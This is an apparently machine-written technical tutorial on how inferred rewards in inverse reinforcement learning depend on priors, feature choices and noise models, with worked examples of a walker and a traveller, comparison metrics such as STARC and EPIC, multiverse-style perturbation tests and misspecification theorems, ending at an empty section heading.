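# Sensitivity analysis of inferred rewards to priors, feature sets and human noise models

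## How a reward is inferred and what is assumed along the way

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the observed behaviour of a demonstrator, which may be a person, an animal or a system. A reward function gives each state, action or outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Some researchers use IRL to build machines that copy an expert, and for them a wrong reward does little harm as long as the copy performs well. Others use it to find out what the demonstrator wants, so a wrong reward gives them a wrong answer. Skalse and Abate (2024) call this second use preference elicitation in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*.

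To infer a reward from behaviour, the analyst has to assume how the demonstrator errs, which properties of the world the reward may depend on, and which rewards were plausible before seeing any data. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists sensitivity to prior knowledge among the central challenges of the field. Sensitivity analysis means changing such assumptions, repeating the inference, and checking which conclusions about the reward still hold.

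### A walk home

Suppose a woman walking home from work each evening reaches a junction. From there, the main road takes 10 minutes and the park route takes 15, 10 of them under trees. Over 100 evenings, she takes the park route 73 times. What can we infer from her choices about what she wants?

The usual formal description is a Markov decision process. The places she can be (office, junction, park, road, home) are states, and the turns she can take are actions. Each action leads to a next state with some probability, which matters only if the outcome is uncertain, for example because the park gate is sometimes shut. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state; at the junction, she seems to choose the park 73 per cent of the time. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number to each move from state s to state s′ by action a. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a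 reward t steps ahead by γ^t. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along a path, and one policy is better than another if its expected return is higher.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from a policy, or from a sample of the policy's behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Early IRL methods looked for a single reward. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed in 2007 to infer a probability distribution over rewards instead, because behaviour rarely contains enough information to pick out one. They drew a decision problem with four states in which at least three quite different rewards, each with its peak in a different state, explain the same policy. Their rule is Bayes' theorem:

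P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

The prior, P(R), is the distribution over rewards before the analyst takes the behaviour into account. The posterior, P(R | behaviour), is the distribution afterwards. The likelihood, P(behaviour | R), is the probability of the observed behaviour if R were the true reward.

To compute a likelihood the analyst needs a noise model, an assumed link from reward to behaviour that includes how the demonstrator errs. A very common one is Boltzmann rationality:

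P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), with the sum over all actions a′ open in s

Here Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks better actions. At β = 0 she picks at random. At any moderate β she often picks the worse of two actions that are almost equally good. At large β she takes the best action nearly every time.

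The likelihood of the record is the product of these probabilities over all observed choices. Ramachandran and Amir justify the product by assuming that the demonstrator tries to maximise her reward (rather than, for instance, explore) and that her policy stays the same over time. A walker who spent her first month trying out routes would violate both assumptions.

Computing Q requires a further choice. Ramachandran and Amir compute it as if the demonstrator will make no more mistakes after the current step. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the same formula with the Q of the demonstrator's own policy, which includes later mistakes. If the demonstrator tends to get lost in the park, and knows it, the two definitions give different values of Q.

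With many states it becomes impractical to infer a separate reward for each, so analysts often write the reward as a weighted sum:

r = w · φ

The vector φ holds the features, which are measured properties of a situation, and w holds their weights. For the walker, φ could be minutes walked and minutes under trees. The prior over rewards then becomes a prior over weights, P(w). Chan and van der Schaar regard the linear form as a very restrictive class of rewards that relies on carefully hand-picked features.

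### Where the assumptions enter

The walk home is a simple enough example to show each assumption. If we ignore discounting, the reward has weight w₁ on minutes walked and w₂ on minutes under trees. The park route takes 5 minutes longer than the road and adds 10 minutes under trees, so its advantage is 5w₁ + 10w₂. Under the Boltzmann formula, a 73 per cent share for the park means that β times this advantage is about 1.

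The size of the inferred preference depends on the assumed noise model. From the same hundred evenings, an analyst who assumes β = 2 concludes that the park is better by 0.5, while one who assumes β = 0.5 concludes that it is better by 2, four times as much. β is only a setting within one noise model. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) mentions others, including one that makes the probability of a whole path proportional to the exponential of its return and one in which the demonstrator behaves rationally except for occasional lapses. In the Bayesian framework, these models are easy to swap because only the likelihood changes. If the walker's 27 evenings on the road were lapses, their number would carry no information about how strongly she prefers the park.

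The prior matters because different weights can explain the same choices. With β still at 2, 5w₁ + 10w₂ = 0.5. The weights (−0.1, 0.1) satisfy this equation, which means she dislikes walking and likes trees. So do the weights (0.1, 0), which means she likes walking and does not care about trees. Observing another hundred evenings at the same junction would pin down the 73 per cent more exactly but would not distinguish between these two pairs of weights. An analyst whose prior makes a taste for walking very unlikely will, because of that prior, report a high posterior probability that she likes trees.

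The choice of features matters in the same way. Suppose the analyst adds minutes of traffic noise to φ, with 10 for the main road and none for the park. Her choice of the park could then mean that she dislikes walking (−0.1 a minute), dislikes noise (−0.1 a minute) and is indifferent to trees, because the park's reward is still 0.5 higher. An analyst who never measured noise would have attributed her choice to the trees.

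### Priors that nobody wrote down

Many IRL methods have no explicit prior P(R). They maximise some measure of fit, often with a penalty on large rewards. Choi and Kim's *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* showed that several of these methods are equivalent to finding the most probable reward under a suitable likelihood and prior (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate). The penalty in maximum margin planning corresponds to a Gaussian prior, and maximum entropy IRL, which has no penalty, corresponds to a uniform one. Two algorithms in the best-known early paper, by Ng and Russell in 2000, correspond to different priors. Ramachandran and Amir match the algorithm for a fully known optimal policy to a Laplace prior, which favours rewards near zero, while Choi and Kim match the algorithm for sampled paths to a uniform prior.

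How the analyst writes the reward is also a kind of prior. The form w · φ gives probability zero to every reward that is not a weighted sum of the listed features. The choice of units also affects the prior. A prior flat between −1 and 1 per minute of walking allows sixty times as much dislike of walking as one flat between −1 and 1 per hour, though both look neutral. Chan and van der Schaar add that choosing among rewards by maximum margin or maximum entropy may exclude the true reward because it lacks the property that the criterion favours.

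An analyst who states the prior must still choose how to summarise the posterior. Choi and Kim give an example with five states in a row, where one action tends to move right and the other jumps back to the left end. The true reward is 1 at the right end, 0.1 at the left end and 0 between, so moving right is always best. They centred a Gaussian prior on the true reward and supplied only optimal actions as data. The MAP reward gave the correct policy, but under the posterior mean the best action at the left end was to stay there by jumping back. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean gave the wrong action in two states. Choi and Kim use the example to argue for MAP estimates. It also shows that the reported reward can change when only the choice of posterior summary changes.

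### What more data cannot settle

Observing more behaviour in more environments would remove some of this ambiguity, but no amount of data from a single environment would remove all of it. Several different rewards would fit even unlimited data equally well, which is known as partial identifiability. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, her complete policy determines the reward up to two transformations.

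One is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and define

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is 10 in the park and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. Entering the park then brings a bonus of 9, and leaving it one step later brings a penalty of 10, which discounts to 9 as seen from the junction. The bonus and penalty cancel. The same happens for any Φ and any route, apart from a constant that depends only on where she starts, so her choices are the same under R₁ and R₂. But someone reading R₂ would see a large reward for entering the park and a large penalty for going home from it, and might draw conclusions about her motives that her choices don't support.

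The other is redistribution over next states. Suppose the park gate is open on nine evenings in ten. Adding 1 to the reward for finding it open and subtracting 9 from the reward for finding it shut leaves the expected reward of turning towards the park unchanged, so she behaves the same way.

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant does not change how it orders policies. Skalse and Abate cite the proof that two rewards order all policies alike exactly when they differ by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. At a fixed β, however, scaling does change Boltzmann behaviour, since a larger reward means fewer mistakes. Doubling the reward and halving β restores the original behaviour, so the analyst learns the size of the reward only to the extent that she already knew β, as with the factor of four above.

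Demonstrations leave the reward more ambiguous if the demonstrator never errs. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a machine that has learnt to prefer A, then C, then B. Both go to A, but if A is closed off, the machine goes to C, the user's least favourite. A Boltzmann-rational user would have exposed the difference by mistakenly going to B more often than to C, because under that model mistakes that lose less reward are more frequent. Skalse and colleagues similarly point out that when people compare pairs of paths, noisy comparisons carry more information about the reward than perfect ones, but they warn that this depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

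Shaping and redistribution do not affect how policies rank in the environment where the data came from, but redistribution can make the ranking badly wrong in a changed environment. If the council starts shutting the park gate every other evening, the adjustment above no longer averages to zero and instead makes the park worse by 4. More generally, wherever the transition probabilities differ between the old and new environments, a reward that fits the old one perfectly can have any expected value in the new one. This strong form of the result needs rewards that depend on the next state, and an analyst who lets the reward depend only on state and action has excluded redistribution by assumption. Researchers have commonly responded to partial identifiability by adding constraints until only one reward is left, as Skalse and colleagues observe, but the uniqueness then comes from the constraints.

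### Comparing two inferred rewards

An analyst who infers a reward twice, under different assumptions, needs a way to measure how much it has changed. The numerical distance between the two rewards is a poor measure. Multiplying a reward by a thousand moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward is close to its negative even though the two rank policies in opposite order.

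This problem also arises outside contrived cases. Choi and Kim tested several algorithms on a simulated 24-by-24 grid whose reward was a weighted sum of 36 features. Maximum margin planning recovered weights at a distance of 0.85 from the true ones, and the optimal policy for those weights lost 10.74 in value. Maximum entropy IRL recovered weights at a distance of 6.05, but the resulting policy lost only 0.33.

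*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) develops a family of distances that avoid this. The name stands for standardised reward comparison, and computing a distance takes three steps.

1. Canonicalise. Replace each reward by one standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution. One method fixes any policy, computes its expected return V(s) from each state under R, and takes the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the possible next states S′. This is potential shaping with V as the potential, and the averaging removes redistribution.
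2. Normalise. Divide the result by its own size, measured by some norm, so that scale drops out.
3. Measure. Take an ordinary distance between the two standardised rewards. Skalse and Abate use half the Euclidean distance, which runs from 0 to 1.

The STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. It also bounds regret, which is the return lost under one reward by switching to a policy that the other ranks at least as high. A small distance guarantees that the largest such loss is small relative to the range of possible returns, and a large distance guarantees that the loss is substantial for some policies.

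The main earlier alternative is the equivalent-policy invariant comparison, or EPIC, from Gleave and colleagues. EPIC removes shaping by averaging over a chosen distribution of states and actions, then converts the correlation ρ between the two resulting rewards into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). It does not use the environment's transition probabilities. This is an advantage if those may change, but it also means that EPIC treats rewards that differ only by redistribution as different. Skalse and colleagues compared the two approaches on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, and found a correlation with regret of 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

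That improvement is real but not huge, and STARC distances can be hard to estimate. In a simulated robot-arm task, the same team compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself. The true distance is 0, but their sampled estimate was about 0.9, on a scale where complete opposites are 2 apart. The estimates still ranked the tested rewards as expected. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that STARC's best versions need value functions, which take a lot of computation in large environments. EPIC needs less computation but works less well when data cover few transitions. On a 10-by-10 grid there are at least 10,000 conceivable moves, and an agent that steps only to neighbouring squares makes fewer than 400 of them. They propose their own variant for such sparse data.

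### Working without a true reward

Each of these distances compares two rewards. In a simulation, one of them can be the true reward. Gleave and colleagues note that this is rarely possible outside benchmarks, and the true weights of the woman at the junction are unknown. Asking her would help, but her answers would be more behaviour, and the analyst would need another noise model to interpret them.

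The analyst can measure how far apart two inferred rewards are, but not how far either is from the truth. She can still choose a target conclusion, the specific claim about the reward that she cares about, and change the assumptions to find out which ones it depends on (a perturbation test). For every positive β, the 73 evenings imply that the walker values the park above the road, but they imply that the walker likes trees only if the analyst also assumes something about the walker's taste for walking and about traffic noise.

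## A perturbation test worked through on a small example

Suppose a traveller makes ten journeys between the same two places. Each time he can take a fast route or a safe one, which takes 2 minutes longer and avoids one unit of risk (a unit might be one busy road to cross). He takes the safe route eight times. The analyst writes his reward for a journey as

r = w × risk avoided − minutes

Minutes have a weight of −1, so w is the number of minutes he would give up to avoid one unit of risk. The safe route is better for him by w − 2. The target conclusion is that w exceeds 2, meaning that he values the safety more than the extra time the safe route takes.

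### The procedure

A perturbation test of this conclusion has six steps.

1. Fix the target conclusion before refitting anything. "w exceeds 2" and "w exceeds 3" are different claims, and an analyst who chooses between them afterwards can choose the one that survived.
2. List the defensible alternatives for each assumption: the noise model, the features and the prior.
3. Repeat the inference under each alternative.
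4. Compare the inferred rewards, and also the behaviour they imply.
5. Measure how much the result varies when the assumptions stay the same, by resampling the data and changing the random seed.
6. Report every result, including those that break the conclusion.

Statisticians use a similar procedure, multiverse analysis, for choices such as which outliers to drop. They run every defensible combination of choices on the same data and report all the results. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the method, counts an analysis as defensible if a researcher could justify it to peer reviewers as the only one in the paper. It suggests finding alternatives by reviewing the literature, consulting experts, or asking independent teams for one analysis each. It also recommends preregistration, which means recording the list of alternatives and the reasons for it before seeing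 any results, so that nobody can quietly drop an unwelcome one later.

Earlier work gives little guidance on choosing the rationality coefficient β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, report that it typically either left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it at a heuristic value. They propose measuring β by asking people to act on a reward that the analyst has specified. The analyst could tell the traveller to treat a unit of risk as worth exactly 3 minutes, which makes the safe route better by 1. If he then takes the safe route 73 per cent of the time, β is about 1. This would narrow the range of β worth testing, though a person may err differently when following instructions than on his own journeys.

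### Five noise models

With only two options, the Boltzmann model is what statisticians call a logit model:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w − 2)))

He took the safe route 80 per cent of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1, so β(w − 2) = ln 4 = 1.39. If β is 1, w is 3.39. If β is 0.5, w − 2 must be twice as large, so w is 4.77.

A probit model assumes that he misjudges the difference between the routes by a normally distributed error and takes whichever looks better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes random-utility models, which include probit, as widely used in marketing research. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, he takes the safe route 80 per cent of the time when its true advantage is 0.84, so w is 2.84.

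Another possibility is that his attention lapses on 20 per cent of journeys, when he picks a route at random, and that he follows the logit model with β = 1 on the rest. Lapses then account for 10 of the 80 percentage points for the safe route. The other 70 come from the 80 per cent of journeys when he was paying attention, so he took the safe route on 87.5 per cent of those. The odds are therefore 7 to 1, which gives w = 2 + ln 7 ≈ 3.95.

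The four estimates range from 2.84 to 4.77, but all exceed 2. An analyst who stopped here could report that the conclusion held under every noise model she tried.

Now suppose that he takes the safe route from habit on 70 per cent of journeys, and that the logit model with β = 1 governs the other 30 per cent. Habit then accounts for 70 of the 80 percentage points. The remaining 10 come from the 30 per cent of journeys on which he decides, so he chooses the safe route on only one in three of those. Those odds of 1 to 2 give w = 2 − ln 2 = 1.31, which reverses the conclusion.

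The first four models agree because, in each of them, the probability of taking the safe route rises with its advantage and equals one half when the advantage is zero. Any model with those two properties will infer w > 2 from any share above one half, because it assumes that the option he chooses more often is worth more to him. Adding more models of this kind would therefore not change the conclusion.

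A perturbation test is therefore only as informative as the differences between its alternatives. The logit and probit models are even more alike than their estimates of w. The logit model is equivalent to a random error with a standard deviation of 1.81. If the probit error had the same standard deviation, w would be 3.53, so most of the gap between the probit estimate of 2.84 and the logit estimate of 3.39 comes from the amount of noise rather than its shape. Short and colleagues warn about the same problem in statistics, where analyses that share influential choices can produce nearly identical results, which readers may mistake for robustness. They recommend measuring and reporting how similar the alternatives are.

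For the traveller, the useful alternatives are those in which how often he chooses a route does not reflect how much he values it. Habit is one, if it is strong enough. If he takes the safe route out of habit on a share h of his journeys, he takes it on (0.8 − h)/(1 − h) of the others, which falls below one half once h passes 0.6. So the analyst can report that w exceeds 2 provided that habit accounts for less than 60 per cent of his journeys. This is more useful than calling the result "robust" or "fragile", because a reader who knows the traveller can judge whether the condition holds.

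No list of alternatives will be complete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways, such as loss aversion and framing effects, which random error around the best option does not capture. A noise model that included every known bias would still leave out the unknown ones.

### Comparing the implied behaviour

All five models imply the same behaviour on the recorded journeys but differ on others. Suppose an app plans routes for the traveller, and roadworks lengthen the safe route's detour from 2 minutes to 3. The app would still send him by the safe route with w at 3.39, but not with w at 2.84.

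How much this matters depends on how much he loses, and Ghosal and colleagues also judge inferred rewards by regret. The analyst does not know the true w, but she can treat each estimate in turn as the truth. If the app uses the logit estimate of 3.39 and w is really 2.84, the probit estimate, he loses 0.16 minutes a journey, so the choice between those two models hardly matters to him. If w is really 1.31, the habit estimate, he loses 1.69 minutes, which is more than half of the detour.

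### How much the estimate varies anyway

With only ten journeys, the estimate of w would vary a good deal from sample to sample even if the analyst kept her assumptions fixed. She can measure this variation with a bootstrap, drawing ten journeys at random from the record with replacement, refitting the model, and repeating this many times. If a resample contains seven safe journeys instead of eight, the logit estimate falls from 3.39 to 2.85, about as much as it fell when she switched to probit.

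About 3 per cent of resamples contain five or fewer safe journeys out of ten, which gives a logit estimate of 2 or below. In another 11 per cent, all ten journeys are safe and the estimate is infinite.

The reversal under the habit model is less certain. With nine safe journeys out of ten, the model gives w = 2.69, which restores the conclusion. Nine or ten journeys are safe in 38 per cent of resamples, so ten journeys are too few to say with any confidence that w is below 2, even if the habit model is right.

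More journeys would help with this, but not with the choice of model. If he had taken the safe route on 800 of 1,000 journeys, the standard error of his share would be about 1.3 percentage points. Under the habit model, w exceeds 2 only if the share is above 85 per cent, which would now be four standard errors away. The habit model would then be firmly against the conclusion, while the other four would firmly support it.

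The traveller's w has an exact formula, so it doesn't depend on a random seed. In larger problems, analysts often approximate the posterior by random sampling or train a neural network from a random start. Two runs with identical data and assumptions can then give different rewards, so the analyst should run each alternative with several seeds. If changing the noise model moves the result no more than changing the seed does, she has no evidence that the noise model matters.

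### A feature that always accompanies the safe route

The safe route also happens to run along a river. The analyst adds scenery to the reward, with a weight v:

r = w × risk avoided + v × scenery − minutes

Every safe journey has one unit of scenery and no fast journey has any, so the advantage of the safe route is now w + v − 2. Under the logit model with β = 1, the data determine only the sum, w + v = 3.39. He may care only about risk (w = 3.39, v = 0) or only about the river (w = 0, v = 3.39). As with the walker's taste for trees, more journeys on the same two routes would not separate the two weights.

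The target conclusion now holds only if v is below 1.39, that is, if he would not walk an extra 1.39 minutes for the view. The analyst needs other evidence for that. Leaving scenery out of the model has the same effect as assuming v = 0, so it does not avoid the problem. The limit on v also depends on the noise model. It is 2.77 with β at 0.5 and 0.84 with probit.

Adding a feature can also change what the estimate means. When the model omits scenery, w is the value of everything that comes with avoiding a unit of risk, including the view, but once scenery is added, w is the value of avoiding the risk alone. Short and colleagues describe a similar dispute among statisticians about adding control variables to a regression. Some treat the set of controls as one more choice to vary. Others object that regressions with different controls answer different questions, so differences between their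 results don't measure robustness. Short and colleagues suggest running separate analyses for separate questions if the aim is to test a single model.

*What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, gives an example of what can go wrong. A set of published multiverse analyses in political science had found large variability in results. A critic, Katrin Auspurg, reanalysed them and found that many of the models were no longer justified once she had fixed a clear target, and that those models had produced much of the variability.

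The traveller's analyst can avoid this by stating precisely what she wants to estimate. If she wants to know whether he values the safe route, view included, at more than 2 minutes, then w + v is the right quantity and adding scenery to the model makes no difference. To estimate how many minutes he would give up for safety alone, she needs the model with scenery, and the answer depends on v.

### Changing one assumption or several

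The simplest design changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at a baseline. The baseline here is the logit model with β = 1, no habit and v = 0. Switching to probit gives w = 2.84, and setting v to 1 gives w = 2.39, so the conclusion holds under either change alone. Making both changes gives w = 1.84, and the conclusion fails. Each change reduces the margin by which the conclusion holds, but testing one assumption at a time would never show that the two together eliminate it.

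The table gives w for all sixteen combinations of four noise models, two levels of habit and two values of v. The noise model applies to the non-habitual journeys.

| Noise model | No habit, v = 0 | No habit, v = 1 | 70% habit, v = 0 | 70% habit, v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, β = 1 | 3.39 | 2.39 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| Logit, β = 0.5 | 4.77 | 3.77 | 0.61 | −0.39 |
| Probit, unit noise | 2.84 | 1.84 | 1.57 | 0.57 |
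| 20% lapses, logit otherwise | 3.95 | 2.95 | 1.11 | 0.11 |

Halving β raises w from 3.39 to 4.77 without habit, but lowers it from 1.31 to 0.61 with 70 per cent habit. A smaller β enlarges the inferred advantage of whichever route the model favours, and under the habit model that is the fast route. An analyst who varied β only at the baseline would have thought that a lower β makes the conclusion safer.

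Changing one assumption at a time takes six fits here, including the baseline, against sixteen for the full grid. The gap widens quickly as assumptions are added, because the size of the grid is the product of the number of options for each assumption. Rohrer and colleagues note that some published multiverse analyses run to billions of models. If the grid is too large to compute, the analyst can fit a random sample of it. Varying one assumption at a time can still show, with few fits, which assumptions matter most near the baseline and hence which ones to combine.

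Short and colleagues advise judging whole combinations, because options that are reasonable separately can be unreasonable together. If habit determines 70 per cent of journeys and lapses determine 20 per cent of the rest, the logit model governs only 24 per cent, so the analyst would be inferring w from two or three real decisions. She could reasonably exclude that combination if she says so and explains why.

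### Reporting all the results

A specification curve is one way to display such a set of results. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) plots every estimate in order of size and marks below each one the choices that produced it. It includes every specification (combination of choices) that is consistent with the theory, statistically valid and not redundant. Its example of redundancy is using both log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1), which transform a variable in nearly the same way.

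They tried the method on a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Five decisions, such as which storms to include and how to measure the femininity of a name, gave 1,728 reasonable specifications. The estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more deaths for a storm with a feminine name. Most had the sign the original researchers predicted, but only 37 of these were statistically significant. Critics had already published four letters disputing particular choices, such as the treatment of the deadliest storms. The curve made it unnecessary to settle those disputes, because even with the original set of storms and the original treatment of damage, changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the effect nonsignificant.

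A specification curve for the traveller would plot the sixteen estimates in order, from −0.39 to 4.77. All eight estimates with habit and one of the eight without it would fall below 2, so a reader could see at once that habit matters most.

Simonsohn and colleagues also test the curve as a whole. They shuffle the names among the storms, so that any link between name and deaths is accidental, and refit all 1,728 specifications. They repeat this many times to see what curves chance alone produces. A similar, simpler test for the traveller supposes that he chooses each route by tossing a coin. He would then have a 5.5 per cent chance of taking the safe route on at least eight of ten journeys. Tests like these assess whether luck could explain a result, but they can't rule out habit, which would reliably produce a high share of safe journeys.

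The proportion of cases in which w exceeds 2 depends on which alternatives the analyst listed and how finely she divided them. It is 7 of 16 in the full table but would be 7 of 8 without the habit columns, from the same ten journeys, so it is a mistake to read 7 of 16 as a probability of 44 per cent. Rohrer and colleagues call this mistake the "illusion of probability". The alternative is to treat every result from a justified specification as possible, however rare it is in the table. They concede that readers and authors find this unattractive, because a single justified specification can then keep a question open.

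They also doubt that multiverse analysis can settle disagreements, because researchers may disagree about which analyses belong in the set. One team ran a specification-curve analysis of three data sets on adolescents' use of digital technology and concluded that any association with well-being was small. A second team questioned some of the choices, ran its own specification-curve analysis of the same data, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being. Gelman helped to introduce multiverse analysis in 2016, and he and his co-authors now recommend it mainly for reflection and criticism. That use suits a perturbation test. A single justified failure is informative even if the list of alternatives is incomplete, but if there are no failures, the test shows robustness only to the alternatives on the list.

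### Reading a failure

A conclusion that fails under some alternative may still be true. The habit model shows that the ten journeys support w > 2 only if habit is weak, not that w is below 2. The analyst should therefore state the conclusion as conditional on weak habit.

In this example, she cannot remove the failures by discarding alternatives that fit the data badly, because none do. All five noise models match the observed share of 80 per cent exactly and give a probability of 30 per cent to eight safe journeys in ten. The models with scenery fit equally well.

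Preferring the simpler model does not solve this either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that preferring simpler accounts of human decisions cannot rule out some absurd ones, such as the hypothesis that people act to get as little of what they want as possible. In the traveller example, that hypothesis is a logit model with β = −1. It fits the ten journeys perfectly, has no more parameters than the standard model, and gives w = 0.61. Analysts reject it because of beliefs about people that have to come from a source other than the fit.

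With richer data, the models would fit differently, and the analyst would have good reason to doubt one that predicted the traveller's choices on new journeys much worse than the others did. But she could not tell from the poor fit alone which part of the model was wrong. Suppose that some of the safe routes in a larger record run along the river and others do not. A model without scenery might then predict badly under every noise model except a very flexible one, and the analyst would blame the noise model when the problem was the missing feature. A good fit does not show that the inferred reward is correct either, because a flexible enough noise model can fit almost any choices, whatever the reward.

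Discarding alternatives also gives the analyst another way to influence the result. Short and colleagues accept pruning by quality if the criterion is appropriate and explicit, but they rule out choosing analyses by the size of the effect they find, because bias can also produce a large effect. In reward inference, the confidence of the posterior is an equally poor criterion. Ghosal and colleagues show that the posterior concentrates on fewer rewards as the assumed β rises, so an analyst who kept the models with the most confident posteriors would tend to keep those that assume people make the fewest mistakes. It is safer to set a threshold for predictive accuracy in advance, measure that accuracy on choices not used in fitting, and report the results with and without the discarded models.

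A failure also suggests what data to collect next. Suppose the safe route took 6 minutes longer instead of 2. Using the values of w inferred above, the first four noise models predict that he would take it on at most 35 per cent of journeys, and the logit model with β = 1 predicts 7 per cent. The habit model predicts 70 per cent. A few dozen journeys with the longer detour would distinguish the habit model from the others, unless he drops the habit when the detour is long. The analyst would then need to try several lengths. To separate w from v, she needs a safe route with no view, or a scenic one that is no safer.

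## What theorems show about a wrong noise model

A theorem can cover every alternative noise model, whereas a perturbation test covers only those the analyst lists. Two groups have proved such theorems and drawn opposite lessons. Skalse and Abate conclude that a very mild error in the noise model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) conclude in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, under reasonable conditions, the inferred reward improves as the noise model improves.

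### When a wrong noise model is good enough

Skalse and Abate treat a noise model as a function f that maps a reward to a policy. Another function, g, produces the demonstrator's behaviour. If the true reward is R\*, the analyst observes the policy g(R\*) and looks for a reward R′ for which her model predicts that policy, so that f(R′) = g(R\*). She sees the whole policy, as if she had unlimited data, so there is no sampling error.

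The definition also needs a set of rewards the analyst considers possible and a distance d between rewards. The analysis mostly uses the STARC distance, which is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. The model f is ε-robust to g if four conditions hold on the set of possible rewards.

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε. Any reward the analyst infers from the demonstrator's behaviour is within ε of the true one. This is the core of the definition.
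2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε. The inference would be at least this accurate if her model were correct.
3. Im(g) ⊆ Im(f). Every policy that g can produce is one that f produces for some reward. Otherwise she might observe behaviour that is impossible under her model, and the result would depend on how her algorithm handles it.
4. f ≠ g. The two models give different policies for at least one reward, so her model really is wrong.

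The second condition rules out cases where the first holds by luck. Suppose f gives the same policy for two very different rewards, but g never produces that policy. The first condition could then hold merely because the ambiguous behaviour never occurs.

This is a worst-case definition, since a single bad pair of rewards is enough to violate it. Suppose the traveller who chooses between a fast route and a safe one takes the safe route from habit on 10 per cent of journeys. If the safe route is worse for him by 0.1 minutes, the logit model with β = 1 has him choosing it on 47.5 per cent of the other journeys. He then takes it on 52.8 per cent of all journeys, and an analyst who ignores habit infers that he prefers it. So the logit model is not robust to even this much habit. Yet for the record in which he took the safe route 80 per cent of the time, the conclusion that he prefers it held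 for any habit rate below 60 per cent. A failure of robustness over all rewards therefore doesn't mean that the analyst's own conclusion is wrong.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate prove a test for models that satisfy the second condition with a distance of exactly zero. Such a model f is ε-robust to a different model g exactly when, for every possible reward, a demonstrator who follows g behaves as f predicts for some reward within ε of his own.

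Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began with a stricter version of the question, in which the inferred reward must be in the same class as the true one. They defined classes in two ways, grouping rewards that have the same optimal policies or rewards that rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the answers for the three most common noise models.

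If the analyst assumes Boltzmann rationality, she recovers the right optimal policies exactly when the demonstrator takes every action with nonzero probability and takes the best actions most often. The traveller example is a case of this, since every model with these properties implied that w exceeds 2 and the strong-habit model did not. If she needs the whole ranking of policies, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about β, though the true β may vary with the reward.

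The theorem guarantees only the ranking of policies in the environment where the demonstrator acted, so it is consistent with the earlier test, in which halving β raised w from 3.39 to 4.77. The traveller had two routes, and their ranking depends only on whether w exceeds 2, which it did for both values of β. The theorem does not cover a claim such as "w exceeds 4", which concerns how he would choose if the safe route took 4 minutes longer.

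The second model, maximum causal entropy, assumes that the demonstrator maximises his expected return plus α times the randomness (entropy) of his choices along the way. Skalse and Abate suggest that this might describe people because, for example, a traveller may choose a direct train over a slightly faster journey with several changes, since the direct train leaves less room for mistakes. Such a person can choose a worse action more often than the one that would be best for a perfect planner. If the analyst needs the whole ranking, the model tolerates a wrong α but no other error. Maximum causal entropy behaviour also falls outside the class of errors that the Boltzmann model tolerates, so an analyst who fits a Boltzmann model to such a person may not even recover the right optimal policies.

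The third model, perfect optimality, tolerates no errors once ε is small enough, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions. It fails the second condition even when it is correct. If the demonstrator splits ties evenly, there are finitely many optimal policies but infinitely many ways to rank all policies, so some rewards must share an optimal policy while ranking the other policies differently.

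The two noisy models each tolerate an error in one parameter because changing that parameter has the same effect on behaviour as rescaling the reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Skalse and Abate argue that other noise models in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward should follow the same pattern.

### Small errors in the observed behaviour

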